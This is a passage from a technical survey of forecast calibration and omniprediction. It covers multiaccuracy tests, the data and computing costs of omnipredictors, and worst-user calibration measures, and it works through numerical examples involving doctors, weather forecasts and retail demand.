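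For a benchmark rule, the weight is D(h(x)), so the condition is multiaccuracy for these weights. How many weights this involves depends on the losses:

| Losses | Weights that are enough |
|---|---|
| Those used in linear and logistic regression | The benchmark rules h themselves |
| Any loss, if every benchmark rule is yes-or-no | The rules h themselves and a constant |
| Convex losses that don't change too steeply | max(0, h(x) − θ) for each cutoff θ |
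| All bounded proper losses | Whether h(x) is above θ, for each cutoff θ |

In the first row, D is a straight-line function of the action. For squared error, D(a) = (a − 1)² − a² = 1 − 2a. In the second row, h takes only two values, so D(h(x)) takes at most two values and is therefore a constant plus a multiple of h.

The test in the second row fixes the problem with the majority rule. The 50% forecaster fails this test when the majority rule is used as a weight, because the event happens in three quarters of the cases where the rule guesses "yes". A forecaster that issues 75% in those cases and 25% in the others is calibrated and passes the test. A user who guesses from these forecasts is wrong a quarter of the time, the same as the majority rule.

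For convex losses, the 2021 theorem uses fewer weights than this table but requires testing them separately at every forecast. Its guarantee is also weaker. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues constructed a perfectly multicalibrated forecaster whose simulated losses are far from the real ones for a user with a fourth-power loss. That user still does as well as every benchmark rule, but can't trust the forecaster's estimate of the losses.

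### How omniprediction differs from decision calibration

Decision calibration and omniprediction do not imply each other. The base-rate forecaster is decision-calibrated for every user, but it is not an omnipredictor if some benchmark rule does better than the best constant action. In the first section, for example, the first doctor was given a 30% forecast for every patient and tested them all, for an average loss of 0.07. Testing only the high-risk half would have reduced the loss to 0.045. If that rule is in the benchmark class, the omniprediction error is at least 0.025.

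The doctor couldn't discover this from the forecasts. If every patient really had a 30% risk, testing only half of them would give an average loss of 0.17, so the better rule looks much worse than testing everyone. The forecaster estimates the doctor's own loss correctly but is badly wrong about the benchmark rule's loss.

Suppose a forecaster says 90% when the event is certain and 10% when it is impossible, and each case occurs half the time. The second doctor, who loses 0.5 for each wrong decision, operates at 90% and doesn't operate at 10%. Every decision is right, so the actual loss is zero. But if the forecasts were accurate, one decision in ten would be wrong, for an average loss of 0.05. Because the two losses differ, the forecaster isn't decision-calibrated for this doctor.

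It is still an omnipredictor for every loss if the benchmark class contains only constant rules. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved a general result in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that explains why. If an omnipredictor's forecasts are moved toward the true probabilities, even by different amounts in different cases, the result is still an omnipredictor, with the same error or less. Here, a forecaster that always issues 50% is calibrated and so matches every constant rule. Moving its forecasts toward the true probabilities of 100% and 0% gives 90% and 10%.

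The reason is easy to see for a user with two actions, who changes action only if the forecast crosses their threshold. If the forecast crosses the threshold while moving toward the true probability, the true probability is also on the new side, so the new action is better.

Misstated probabilities can still increase a user's loss. Suppose that the second doctor can also refer a patient to a specialist, at a fixed loss of 0.03. Acting on the forecasts appears to give an expected loss of 0.05 per patient, so the doctor refers everyone and loses 0.03 instead. This matches the best constant rule, as omniprediction guarantees. But the doctor would have lost nothing by treating 90% as certain and 10% as impossible. Decision calibration would have prevented this mistake.

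An omnipredictor can be wrong about the overall frequency of the event. In the example with three features, suppose a forecaster issues 100% when the event happens and 50% when it doesn't. Each forecast lies between the 50% forecaster's and the truth, so by the same result, this forecaster is an omnipredictor for convex losses against weighted sums of the features. Its average forecast is 75%, although the event happens only half the time. Casacuberta and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that omniprediction doesn't require calibration, multiaccuracy or even a correct average.

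The two conditions in the later proof do rule out such forecasters. Casacuberta and colleagues show that these conditions are close to necessary for a slightly stronger goal, which is to predict, to within e, how much better or worse the user does than each benchmark rule. Suppose the benchmark class contains all the constant rules, and one action has the same loss whether or not the event happens. The forecasts can't be wrong about that action's loss, so any error in the comparison with it must come from predicting the user's own loss. The forecasts therefore predict the user's own loss to within e, and the loss of every other benchmark rule to within 2e.

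So a forecaster that passes both sets of tests gives its users good decisions and reliable estimates of their losses. If only the decisions matter, the tests may be stricter than necessary.

### Does "every loss" promise too much?

Omniprediction may serve users less well than it seems to. The loss class can include every user's losses, but someone still has to choose the benchmark class, and a weak benchmark makes the guarantee nearly meaningless. For example, the 50% forecaster matches every weighted sum of the three features for every convex loss, even though a user who knew the pattern could predict the outcome perfectly from those features.

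The obvious response would be to allow every possible rule as a benchmark, but this makes the problem intractable. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, consider all users with losses between 0 and 1. Let G be the largest average loss that any of them could have avoided by knowing the true probabilities, and let d be the average distance between the forecasts and those probabilities. Then

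d²/210 ≤ G ≤ 2d.

A forecaster can therefore make G small only by learning the true probabilities. If the forecaster knows only that these probabilities change gradually with k features, then in the worst case d shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of cases. With ten features, reducing d to 0.1 would take about a trillion cases, ignoring constants.

Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues point out that even estimating how far a forecaster falls short of the best possible decisions is often infeasible. An outcome that depends on the features in a sufficiently complicated way looks like a coin toss to anyone with limited data and computing time. A benchmark class avoids this problem because we can at least compare a forecaster with rules that we can write down.

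The objection also applies to ordinary machine learning, where someone has to choose both a single loss to minimize and a class of models. Omniprediction removes the need to choose the loss, which is the harder choice to make for other people because it depends on what they value. The benchmark class specifies which features and kinds of rule to consider. The forecaster's builder can publish it, and users can ask for additions. If a hospital already uses its own yes-or-no rule, the builder needs to add only one weight to the multiaccuracy tests to cover that rule for every loss the hospital might have. Enlarging the benchmark class never weakens the guarantee against the rules already in it.

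The objection to the slogan is correct, but the guarantee can still be useful. Matching the best rule in the benchmark class, whatever your losses, matters if the class contains the rules people would otherwise have used, but means little if it contains only constant rules.

The benchmark comparison is also an average over all cases, so an omnipredictor can do worse than a benchmark rule for a particular group of patients. Gopalan and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by multiplying each benchmark rule by an indicator of group membership and requiring multicalibration for the products. The guarantee then holds within each group, but the error bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the bound is about 100 times as large as for the whole population. *Panprediction* (2025) builds this kind of protection into its definition,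 which requires one forecaster to compete with the benchmark rules for every loss and on every group in a collection.

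## What omniprediction costs compared with minimizing one loss

The first methods for training an omnipredictor, which has to serve every user in its loss class, needed far more data than training a rule for a single user. By 2026, researchers had shown that yes-or-no outcomes require almost no extra data, although the extra computing may not be negligible.

The VC dimension d of the benchmark class is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For rules that separate yes from no with a straight line in two features, d is 3. When the single loss is the rate of wrong guesses, finding a rule within ε of the best in the class takes about d/ε² cases, ignoring constants, or 1,200 for d = 3 and ε = 0.05. No method can do better in general, so an omnipredictor that covers this loss among others needs at least as many.

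### Where the early methods lost data

In 2023, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues built omnipredictors by making a forecaster both fully calibrated and multiaccurate. According to Noarov and Roth, this method needs about d/ε⁴ + 1/ε¹⁰ cases. At ε = 0.1, the second term is 10 billion, while minimizing a single loss takes about 100d cases.

Requiring full calibration accounted for most of the excess cases. When Okoroafor and colleagues replaced it with a weaker condition and kept the rest of the algorithm the same, the number of cases needed fell by a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is a million at ε = 0.1. One would expect the remaining 1/ε⁴ from a method that corrects its forecasts up to 1/ε² times and needs about 1/ε² fresh cases for each correction.

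No algorithm can achieve both full calibration and multiaccuracy with as few cases as it takes to minimize one loss. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that achieving both to within ε takes at least about ε^(−2.5) cases, even if the only multiaccuracy weight is h(x) = x. The two requirements conflict because a forecaster keeps its calibration error small by issuing only a few different forecasts, each used for many cases, but needs more forecasts to follow how the outcome changes with x, as multiaccuracy requires. At ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 100,000 cases, compared with 10,000 for one loss. The best method they found takes about ε⁻³ cases, or a million, and is too slow to use.

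### Why thresholds are enough

The weaker condition relies on the fact, from the first section, that a user who best responds turns any loss into a proper loss. Proper losses for yes-or-no outcomes have a simple structure, which is easiest to see when the user has only two actions.

Take a user who acts when the forecast is above c. Split the average forecast error into the part above the threshold and the part below it:

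U = E[(y − f(x)) · 1{f(x) > c}]
V = E[(y − f(x)) · 1{f(x) ≤ c}].

As before, the gap between the user's real and simulated loss is the average of D(a)(y − f(x)), where a is the chosen action and D(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0). This user chooses one action above c and the other below, so the gap is

D(act) · U + D(do not act) · V.

If U and V are both zero, the gap is zero whatever the losses are. For the first doctor, who has c = 0.1, the gap is −0.1U + 0.9V.

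For a user with more actions, D falls in several steps, as the previous section showed. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the steps add up to at most 2, no matter how many actions there are. Keeping errors small on each side of every threshold therefore protects all users at once.

Okoroafor and colleagues call this condition proper calibration. Let τ be the largest value of |V − U| over all thresholds. They prove that for losses between −1 and 1, the largest gap any user can face is between τ and 2τ. The two-step proof from the previous section then shows that the omniprediction error is at most this largest gap plus the largest multiaccuracy violation.

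For example, suppose a forecaster issues 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, equally often, and the true frequencies are 10%, 10%, 30%, 30% and so on up to 90%, 90%. Every forecast is off by 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.05. But the errors alternate in direction and cancel in pairs, so τ is only 0.01.

Random noise cancels in the same way. With n cases spread over m different forecasts, chance alone produces a calibration error of about √(m/n). Summing the deviations on one side of a threshold cancels most of them and leaves an error of about 1/√n. With 10,000 cases and 100 forecasts, these errors are about 0.1 and 0.01. A forecaster can therefore use an arbitrarily fine grid of forecasts without needing more data.

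However, proper calibration doesn't guarantee low swap regret for users with many actions. In the example, a user who reports a probability and is scored by squared error could lower their loss by replacing every 5% with 10%, and the threshold tests barely detect this.

### The same regret as for one loss

When cases arrive in sequence, Okoroafor and colleagues use a method much like the betting opponent described earlier. It keeps a weight on every threshold, and on every pair of a loss and a benchmark rule. With R benchmark rules and N losses, the expected regret after T rounds is at most of order

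√(T log(RNT)).

With R rules and T rounds, the best possible regret for one loss is about √(T log R). Ignoring constants, this is about 2,600 for a thousand rules and a million rounds. Serving a thousand losses at once raises the bound to about 5,300, or 0.005 per round. Even for the infinite class of all losses that don't change too steeply with the action, the regret is still about √(T log R), up to a factor of √(log T). An earlier section showed that no forecaster can keep its full calibration error this low.

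Keeping a weight for each pair of loss and rule becomes impractical when there are many rules. A variant of the algorithm instead uses a second learner to choose a single multiaccuracy test in each round, so the forecaster keeps 2T + 1 weights instead of about RN + 2T.

### Why the first efficient omnipredictors were random

The sequential method can also learn from a fixed population. It processes the data one case at a time and produces a new forecaster after each case. To forecast for a new patient, it picks one of these forecasters at random. Okoroafor and colleagues proved that a refined version needs only about d/ε² cases, where d now measures the richness of the multiaccuracy tests. This version covers all losses of bounded variation, meaning that the ups and downs of D add up to at most 2. These include every bounded loss that is convex or proper.

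Averaging the forecasters instead of picking one at random would remove the randomness, but it can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an event never happens, two forecasters give it a 40% chance and a third gives it 80%. A user who acts when the forecast is above 50% and picks a forecaster at random is wrong a third of the time. The average forecast is 53%, so a user who relies on it is wrong every time.

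When forecasts are random, identical patients can get different forecasts, and so can one patient who asks twice. If two patients' forecasts fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold, one gets treated and the other doesn't, for no reason a doctor could explain. The guarantee on average losses still holds, but a patient who sees both forecasts has good reason to distrust them. Noarov and Roth add that randomness makes forecasts harder to audit and reproduce.

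### Merging one rule per threshold

In a 2026 COLT paper, Gibbs and Tibshirani gave a deterministic method for proper losses. Its error after n cases is about √(d/n), the same as for a single loss up to logarithmic factors. The benchmarks are forecasters, and the guarantee covers every user with bounded losses who takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast.

The method relies on the fact that every bounded proper loss is a mixture of the losses of users with a single threshold, apart from some technicalities about ties, so the worst case is always one of those users. About √n evenly spaced thresholds are enough. The method finds the best benchmark rule for each threshold, then merges the rules into one forecaster.

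One of their simulated examples shows why merging takes some care. The example has one feature, x, with three possible values, and the benchmark rules are linear functions of x. The table shows the best linear rules for users with thresholds of 35% and 75%.

| x | Share of cases | True probability | Best rule at 35% | Best rule at 75% | Merged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 30% | Do not act | Act | 35% or less |
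| 0.45 | 60% | 90% | Act | Act | Above 75% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 40% | Act | Do not act | Between 35% and 75% |

The 75% user would like to act only at x = 0.45, but a linear rule can't single out the middle value. The user's rule therefore also acts at 0.05, which does less harm than acting at 0.85. In the last two rows, one forecast can satisfy both users' rules. In the first row it can't, because no forecast is both above 75% and at most 35%. The method settles the conflict by checking how often the event happened in those cases. It happened about 30% of the time, so the method sets the forecast below both thresholds.

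With the merged forecaster, the 35% user takes the same actions as before. The 75% user no longer acts at x = 0.05 and does better than with any linear rule. With many thresholds, there are too many patterns of disagreement to check each one, so the method merges neighboring rules in pairs, then merges the results, and so on.

Gibbs and Tibshirani also tested merging on forecasts of whether a Walmart store would sell at least one unit of an item on a given day. The benchmark class was 43 forecasters from a public competition. They chose the best forecaster for each threshold on one day's data, combined them using data from a week later, and measured the results a week after that. The method based on full calibration and multiaccuracy did worst, and was worse even than the best single forecaster. Merging needed more data than a randomized sequential method, but the two did about equally well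 once there was enough. Each method ran with its best settings, which a user wouldn't know in advance. In the simulations, though, merging worked best with its one tuning parameter set to zero.

### Freezing the randomness

Merging relies on the special structure of proper losses. In June 2026, Noarov and Roth removed the randomness for much broader classes. Their theorem covers any finite list of tests, each with a weight between −1 and 1 that may depend on both the case and the forecast. A deterministic forecaster that passes every test to within ε can be learned from about log(number of tests)/ε² cases. Omniprediction needs only threshold tests and multiaccuracy tests, so if a finite list can approximate these, deterministic omnipredictors need only about as much data as randomized ones. The theorem also closes a similar gap for panprediction, where the best deterministic method had needed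 about ε⁻³ cases and the randomized one ε⁻².

One way to remove a forecaster's randomness is to flip its coins in advance, once for each possible case, and keep the results. This works if no exact case is common, because the effects of the fixed flips average out, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose half of all patients have identical records and are never ill, and the other half have identical records and are always ill. For the healthy patients, a forecaster predicts a 1/3 chance of illness with probability 2/3, and a 2/3 chance with probability 1/3. For the ill patients, it swaps these probabilities. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But flipping the coins in advance fixes one of the two forecasts for each kind of patient, and the calibration error is then at least 1/6.

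Treating common cases separately by forecasting their observed frequencies isn't enough. In the version for multicalibration with ε = 0.1, records shared by roughly 0.1% to 10% of patients are too common for frozen coin flips and too rare to estimate accurately from the available data.

Noarov and Roth limit the randomness before freezing it. They compute a confidence interval for the true frequency of each exact case that appears in the data and restrict the learner to forecasts close to that interval. This leaves little randomness to freeze in common cases, because their intervals are narrow. Rare cases have wide intervals, but each contributes too little to matter.

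Identical patients now always get the same forecast, but patients whose records differ in some trivial detail may still get different ones, because the coin flips that were fixed were arbitrary. The word "deterministic" therefore suggests more consistency across nearly identical cases than users get.

### What the extra computing costs

These results count the cases each method needs, but some of the methods would take far too long to run. The randomized method that needs d/ε² cases takes time proportional to the number of benchmark rules, which can be enormous. Okoroafor and colleagues also give a fast version, which assumes a procedure that can find the best thresholded benchmark rule for any data set, as ordinary training tries to do. But it needs about d/ε⁴ cases, which is 400 times as many at ε = 0.05. Their paper left open whether a fast method for all losses of bounded variation can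 avoid this increase.

For proper losses, merging similarly assumes that one can find the best benchmark rule for each threshold. Given those rules, merging is quick and needs at most about d/ε² cases. Finding the best rule can be hard, but someone making a single yes-or-no decision also faces this difficulty.

### More than two outcomes

With two outcomes, the sequential forecaster looks for the point where a function s(p) changes sign. With k outcomes, s(p) is a list of k numbers and there is no single crossing point. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, replace the crossing point with a random choice of forecast for which

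E[s(p) · (y − p)] ≤ ε

whichever outcome y occurs. Existing algorithms can find one efficiently, even if s jumps. Farina and Perdomo prove that any learner with low regret over the tests then yields a forecaster whose violation of every test is at most that regret, apart from the small ε. By the two-step proof, the omniprediction error is at most twice as large.

If the learner uses the betting method, its regret over N tests after T rounds is about √(T log N), which doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, k. With 50 hospitals and 100 benchmark rules, 50 tests cover the hospitals' own decisions and 5,000 cover the rules. After 10,000 rounds, each average violation is at most about 0.03, ignoring constants, whether there are ten possible diseases or a thousand. The computing time does depend on k, and covering every user with K actions would still require the hard search described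 earlier.

With numerical outcomes, it isn't obvious what to forecast. Suppose the retailer from the previous section can stock any amount t between 0 and 1, and demand y is also between 0 and 1. At a wholesale price of c and a retail price of 1, the loss is ct − min(t, y). Stocking slightly more costs c per unit and pays off only if demand exceeds t, so the best t is the one that demand exceeds with probability c. As c changes, the retailer needs a different point on the demand distribution, so a forecast of average demand is not enough.

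Gopalan and colleagues look for the shortest list of averages, which they call sufficient statistics, that lets every user in a loss class choose a nearly optimal action. For the loss (y − t)⁴, the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ are enough. For a class of losses, the length of the list depends on the class's approximate rank, which is the smallest number of functions of y whose weighted sums can approximate every loss in the class to within ε at each fixed action.

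For losses that don't change too steeply with y, the rank is about 1/ε. One can divide the range of y into 1/ε intervals and forecast the probability of each. If the losses are also convex in y, as the retailer's are, Gopalan and colleagues prove that about ε^(−2/3) functions are enough and that no list can be much shorter. At ε = 0.01, convexity reduces the number of statistics from about 100 to about 22.

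Using fewer statistics matters because their algorithm calibrates all of them jointly, so its running time grows exponentially with their number. If each statistic could take ten values, reducing them from 100 to 22 would cut the number of combinations from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²², which is still far too many in practice. Lu, Roth and Shi found a way around this in 2025. Their bounds for nonlinear losses are polynomial in 1/ε when the outcome is a single number, but grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the outcome.

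It is much easier to serve only the users who need one feature of the distribution, such as its mean or its median. Gibbs and Tibshirani point out that their merging method extends to all proper losses for any one such feature. Whether the method can also serve users who need several features at once is an open question.

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. In every row, d measures the richness of the benchmark class or its tests, though the exact meaning of d varies slightly between rows.

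| Setting | Losses | Cases or regret | What the computation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, fixed population | One loss | d/ε² | Finding the best rule for that loss |
| Yes-or-no, fixed population | Many losses, with full calibration (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues) | d/ε⁴ + 1/ε¹⁰ | Finding rules correlated with the errors |
| Yes-or-no, fixed population | Bounded variation (Okoroafor and colleagues) | d/ε², randomized | Time proportional to the number of rules |
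| Yes-or-no, fixed population | Bounded variation (Okoroafor and colleagues) | d/ε⁴, randomized | Finding the best thresholded rule for any data set |
| Yes-or-no, fixed population | Bounded proper losses (Gibbs and Tibshirani) | d/ε², deterministic | Finding the best rule for each threshold |
| Yes-or-no, fixed population | Any class covered by N tests (Noarov and Roth) | log(N)/ε², deterministic | Working through the list of tests |
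| Yes-or-no, in sequence | N losses and R rules (Okoroafor and colleagues) | √(T log(RNT)), randomized | A weight for every pair of loss and rule |
| k outcomes, in sequence | Any class with a learner for its tests (Farina and Perdomo) | Twice the learner's regret, randomized | The learner, and a solver for the random choice of forecast |
| Numerical, fixed population | Convex and not too steep (Gopalan and colleagues) | No more than the running time | Time exponential in about ε^(−2/3) |

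## Measuring a forecaster by the worst loss any user could suffer

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so anyone choosing between forecasters needs a way to score imperfect ones. If the user is known, the obvious score is that user's average loss. Squared error can be computed without knowing the user, but it can favor a forecaster that hurts some users.

Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a forecaster gives every patient a forecast of 0% or 100%, and is right for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. Its squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But the first doctor, who tests patients whose forecast is above 10%, has an average loss of 0.10 when using these forecasts, compared with 0.05 when testing everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues use the same forecaster, with bets in place of tests, to argue for scoring forecasters by their worst-served user.

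### Two measures and three forecasters

Their measure, U-calibration error, asks how much any user could have saved by ignoring the forecasts and always taking the same action:

U-calibration error = max over ℓ of { E[ℓ(a*(f(x)), y)] − minₐ E[ℓ(a, y)] }.

The maximum covers every loss function with values between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, compare the user with a stronger alternative. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user could have saved by reinterpreting the forecasts, for example by reading every 30% as 45%:

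calibration decision loss = max over ℓ and r of { E[ℓ(a*(f(x)), y)] − E[ℓ(a*(r(f(x))), y)] }.

Here r can be any function that replaces one forecast with another. The best r replaces each forecast with the true frequency behind it.

The table compares three invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 60 of them rainy. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error e | U-calibration error | Calibration decision loss |
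|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 55% on all 100 days | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Stepped | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on 20 days each, of which 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 are rainy | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Underconfident | 25% on the 40 dry days, 75% on the 60 rainy days | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each measure picks a different winner.

The constant forecaster does the most harm to a user with a threshold of 55%. For this user, carrying an umbrella on a dry day adds 1 to the loss, and carrying one on a rainy day reduces it by 0.818. The user never carries an umbrella, but always carrying one would have reduced the loss by 0.6 × 0.818 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.091 per day. The two worst-user measures agree here because, when the forecast never changes, reinterpreting it amounts to choosing one action for every day.

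The stepped forecaster's forecasts are all 10 percentage points too low, but a user with two actions is hurt by at most one of them. A user who loses 1 for each mistake carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50%. This user goes without one on the 20 days with a 50% forecast, though it rains on 60% of them. Carrying one would have cut the average loss by 0.2 on those days, or by 0.04 averaged over all days. The other four errors don't change this user's best action, because the forecast and the true frequency are on the same side of the threshold. The U-calibration error comes from a user with a threshold of 10%, who should have carried an umbrella on the 10% days too.

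Every user of the underconfident forecaster does at least as well as with any fixed action. But suppose a user loses 1 for each wrong guess and can instead take a taxi for a loss of just under 0.25. The forecasts make the taxi look best every day, although the user could have avoided all loss by reading 25% as 0% and 75% as 100%.

Hu and Wu prove that calibration decision loss is at least as large as U-calibration error and lies between e² and 2e. The upper bound is the 2e bound from the first section. The lower bound comes from a user who reports a probability and has squared loss. When the forecast is p and the true frequency is q, this user could reduce their loss by (p − q)², and the average of these reductions is at least e².

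### What a fixed action leaves out

A forecaster's U-calibration error can approach zero even when its forecasts are poor. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster that always reports the past frequency of the event. Suppose it rains every day for the first half of the year and never in the second half. The forecasts stay at 100% until midyear, then fall slowly toward 50%. A user with a threshold of 50% therefore carries an umbrella through the dry half of the year. Always carrying one or never carrying one would have been just as bad, so this user has no regret, and the forecaster's U-calibration error approaches zero as the number of days grows. Its ordinary calibration error is about 0.35 (the paper gives 0.5 or more, which appears to be a mistake).

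Any miscalibrated forecaster leaves some user with swap regret, but Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that this always matters. Low swap regret stops an opponent who chooses the outcomes from exploiting the user's habits. For something like the weather, which no opponent controls, they see no obvious benefit from full calibration. The umbrella example suggests one, because better advice would have helped that user.

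### Rates for forecasts made in sequence

When an adversary picks the outcomes, the lowest total calibration error a forecaster can guarantee over T rounds lies between T^0.54389 and T^(2/3). The two worst-user measures can grow more slowly. The algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues keeps total U-calibration error to about √T, and Hu and Wu's algorithm keeps total calibration decision loss to about √T log T. No forecaster can guarantee slower growth than √T for either measure, because even fair coin flips produce regret of that size by chance.

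The first algorithm draws its forecasts at random. If ȳ is the frequency of the event so far, the chance that the forecast in round t is at or below c is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(t − 1)(c − ȳ)/√T)).

Suppose T is 10,000 and it has rained on 60% of days so far. A user with a threshold of 50% then carries an umbrella with probability 55% after 100 days and 88% after 1,000. Hedge, a standard learning method that favors actions with a good record, would have given this user the same probabilities. The same holds at every other threshold, so all users with two actions have low regret at once. Users with more actions also have low regret, because their losses are mixtures of two-action losses.

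Hu and Wu's result relies on the effect seen with the stepped forecaster. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 different forecast values 100 times each, and chance puts each value off by about 0.1. The calibration error is then about 0.1. But a user with two actions is harmed only by forecasts within 0.1 of their threshold, which are about a fifth of the total, and most of those do little harm. More generally, errors of size T^(−1/4) affect only about T^(−1/4) of the forecasts for each such user, so the average loss is about T^(−1/2). Hu and Wu's bound also covers every user's swap regret, no matter how many actions the user has.

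Ignoring constants, the logarithm means that Hu and Wu's √T log T bound becomes smaller than T^(2/3) only after about 20 million rounds. At a million rounds, √T log T is about 14,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

### Why calibration decision loss is hard to estimate

Linear programming can quickly compute the calibration decision loss from a complete table of forecasts and true frequencies, but the true frequencies are unknown. If a forecaster rarely repeats a forecast, a sample has only one outcome for most forecasts, and in hindsight a user could have reinterpreted each of those forecasts as the outcome that followed it.

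Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. However large the sample, all the forecasts in it are different, so a user with squared loss seems to have an avoidable loss of about 0.24, although the true figure is zero.

Any measure that never understates a best responder's swap regret has this problem. The same sample could be the whole population of another forecaster, whose users really could have avoided that loss. The measure must be high for that population, so it can't approach zero on samples from the calibrated forecaster.

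U-calibration error avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how often it rains at each forecast value. For a user with two actions, we only need to know what share of rainy days, and of dry days, had forecasts below the threshold where the user switches actions. From n cases, we can estimate these shares to within about 1/√n for all thresholds at once.

### Limiting how users may reinterpret forecasts

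One remedy is to restrict the reinterpretations of the forecasts that users are compared with. In their 2025 work on efficient calibration, Gopalan and colleagues show that the number of cases needed to estimate the loss then depends on how many ways the allowed reinterpretations can sort forecasts into those above and below a threshold. If d is the largest number of forecasts that they can sort in every possible way, about d/ε² cases are enough for an estimate within ε, and at least about √d are necessary.

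Restricting reinterpretations to gradual ones, which never change faster than the forecast, doesn't help. A gradual function can wiggle slightly above and below 50%, and a user with a threshold of 50% then acts on whichever forecasts the function moves above it. Finer wiggles can sort more forecasts in this way, so d is infinite and no finite sample is enough.

Monotone reinterpretations, which never reverse the order of two forecasts, have d = 1. Loss relative to them is therefore easy to estimate, and a method from the 1950s called pool adjacent violators can remove it. The method performs isotonic regression, which means finding the monotone reinterpretation with the lowest squared error. It replaces each forecast with its observed frequency, then merges any neighbors that are out of order and repeats until none are. Here is an example with ten days for each forecast:

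| Forecast | Rainy days out of 10 | Observed frequency | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 80% | 9 | 90% | 90% |

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is nearly as good as the best monotone reinterpretation for every bounded proper loss, not just squared error. The table suggests why. A user with a threshold of 35% would like to act on the 40% forecasts but not on the 60% ones, which no monotone rule allows. Acting only on the 60% forecasts would be worse than acting on neither. That leaves acting on both or on neither, and which is better depends only on whether their combined frequency of 40% is above the user's threshold. The same is true for every other threshold between 30% and 50%.

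Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone reinterpretations detect forecasts that are too high or too low overall, but not overconfidence or underconfidence. This seems too harsh, since reading 25% as 0% and 75% as 100% is monotone and completely corrects the underconfident forecaster above. Monotone rules can't correct forecasts that are in the wrong order, like the 40% and 60% forecasts in the table.

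### Adding noise before acting

Another remedy changes how users act. Smooth calibration error is the largest violation detectable by a test whose weight w(p) never changes faster than the forecast p. It is easy to estimate for yes-or-no outcomes, and it barely changes when the forecasts barely change. Calibration decision loss, like ordinary calibration error, can change a lot when the forecasts barely change.

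But a low smooth calibration error doesn't protect users who best respond. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterexample like an earlier one. The event always happens after a forecast of 49% and never after 51%, so a user who acts only when the forecast is above 50% is always wrong. The same user would always be right if they read each forecast p as 1 − p. Moving both forecasts closer to 50% can make the smooth calibration error arbitrarily small, but the user is still always wrong.

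In their solution, the user adds a random number between −σ and σ to each forecast before acting. No reinterpretation of the noisy forecasts can then reduce any user's average loss by more than σ + s/σ, up to a constant factor, where s is the smooth calibration error. More noise makes the user's behavior change more gradually with the forecast, so gradual tests can detect the errors that affect the user, but it also distorts the forecasts. The two terms balance at σ = √s.

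With σ = 0.1, the user in the counterexample is wrong 55% of the time instead of always. But the noise also hurts users of good forecasts. If the event never happens when the forecast is 49% and always happens when it is 51%, a user who acts on the forecasts directly is never wrong, while one who adds noise is wrong 45% of the time. Users can't tell from the smooth calibration error which forecaster they have, because the error is nearly the same for both. The guarantee therefore compares users only with rules that also see noisy forecasts.

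Rounding each forecast to a randomly positioned grid has the same effect on average as adding noise. A hospital could choose the grid once and keep it, so that patients with the same forecast would get the same treatment.

### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues also ask users to round, but they keep the full definition of swap regret. They argue that users can control their own rounding, whereas limiting the reinterpretations requires an assumption about the forecaster's errors that is hard to verify.

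A simple version rounds each forecast down to a multiple of 1/m and doubles the calibration error of the rounded forecasts. By the 2e bound, the swap regret of anyone who best responds to the rounded forecasts is at most this doubled error. For a calibrated forecaster and a sample of T cases, the errors from rounding and from chance are about equal when m is about T^(1/3), as they were for forecasts made in sequence. With a thousand cases, this means rounding to multiples of 10%, with an error of about 0.1. A million cases reduce the error to about 0.01.

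Their own measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, uses a variant of this rounding. It still limits the swap regret of every user who follows the prescribed rule, and they prove that its estimation error shrinks at a nearly optimal rate. Coarse rounding is less useful for users with extreme thresholds. Someone who needs to tell a 2% risk from a 7% risk can't do so if forecasts are rounded down to multiples of 10%, because both become 0%.

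### Many possible outcomes

Worst-user measures are harder to use with more than two outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error. With four or more outcomes, no simple family of users, like those with a single threshold, has losses that generate all the others. Their algorithm for k outcomes limits each user's expected total regret to about k√T. This guarantee is slightly weaker than their yes-or-no result, which limits the expected regret of whichever user turns out to be worst off.

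Hegazy and colleagues instead start from a particular user and reduce each forecast to one number, the payoff that user expects. Their measure, described earlier, is based on the worst interval of expected payoffs. It needs no fixed bins, and adding outcomes doesn't add dimensions to the search.

The table uses the image classifier from earlier and the user who gains 0.55 from acting on an animal and loses 0.45 from acting on a vehicle. It shows this user's payoff from acting on each forecast for "cat or dog".

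| Forecast for "cat or dog" | Share of cases | Expected payoff from acting | Real payoff from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 25% | −0.25 | −0.25 |

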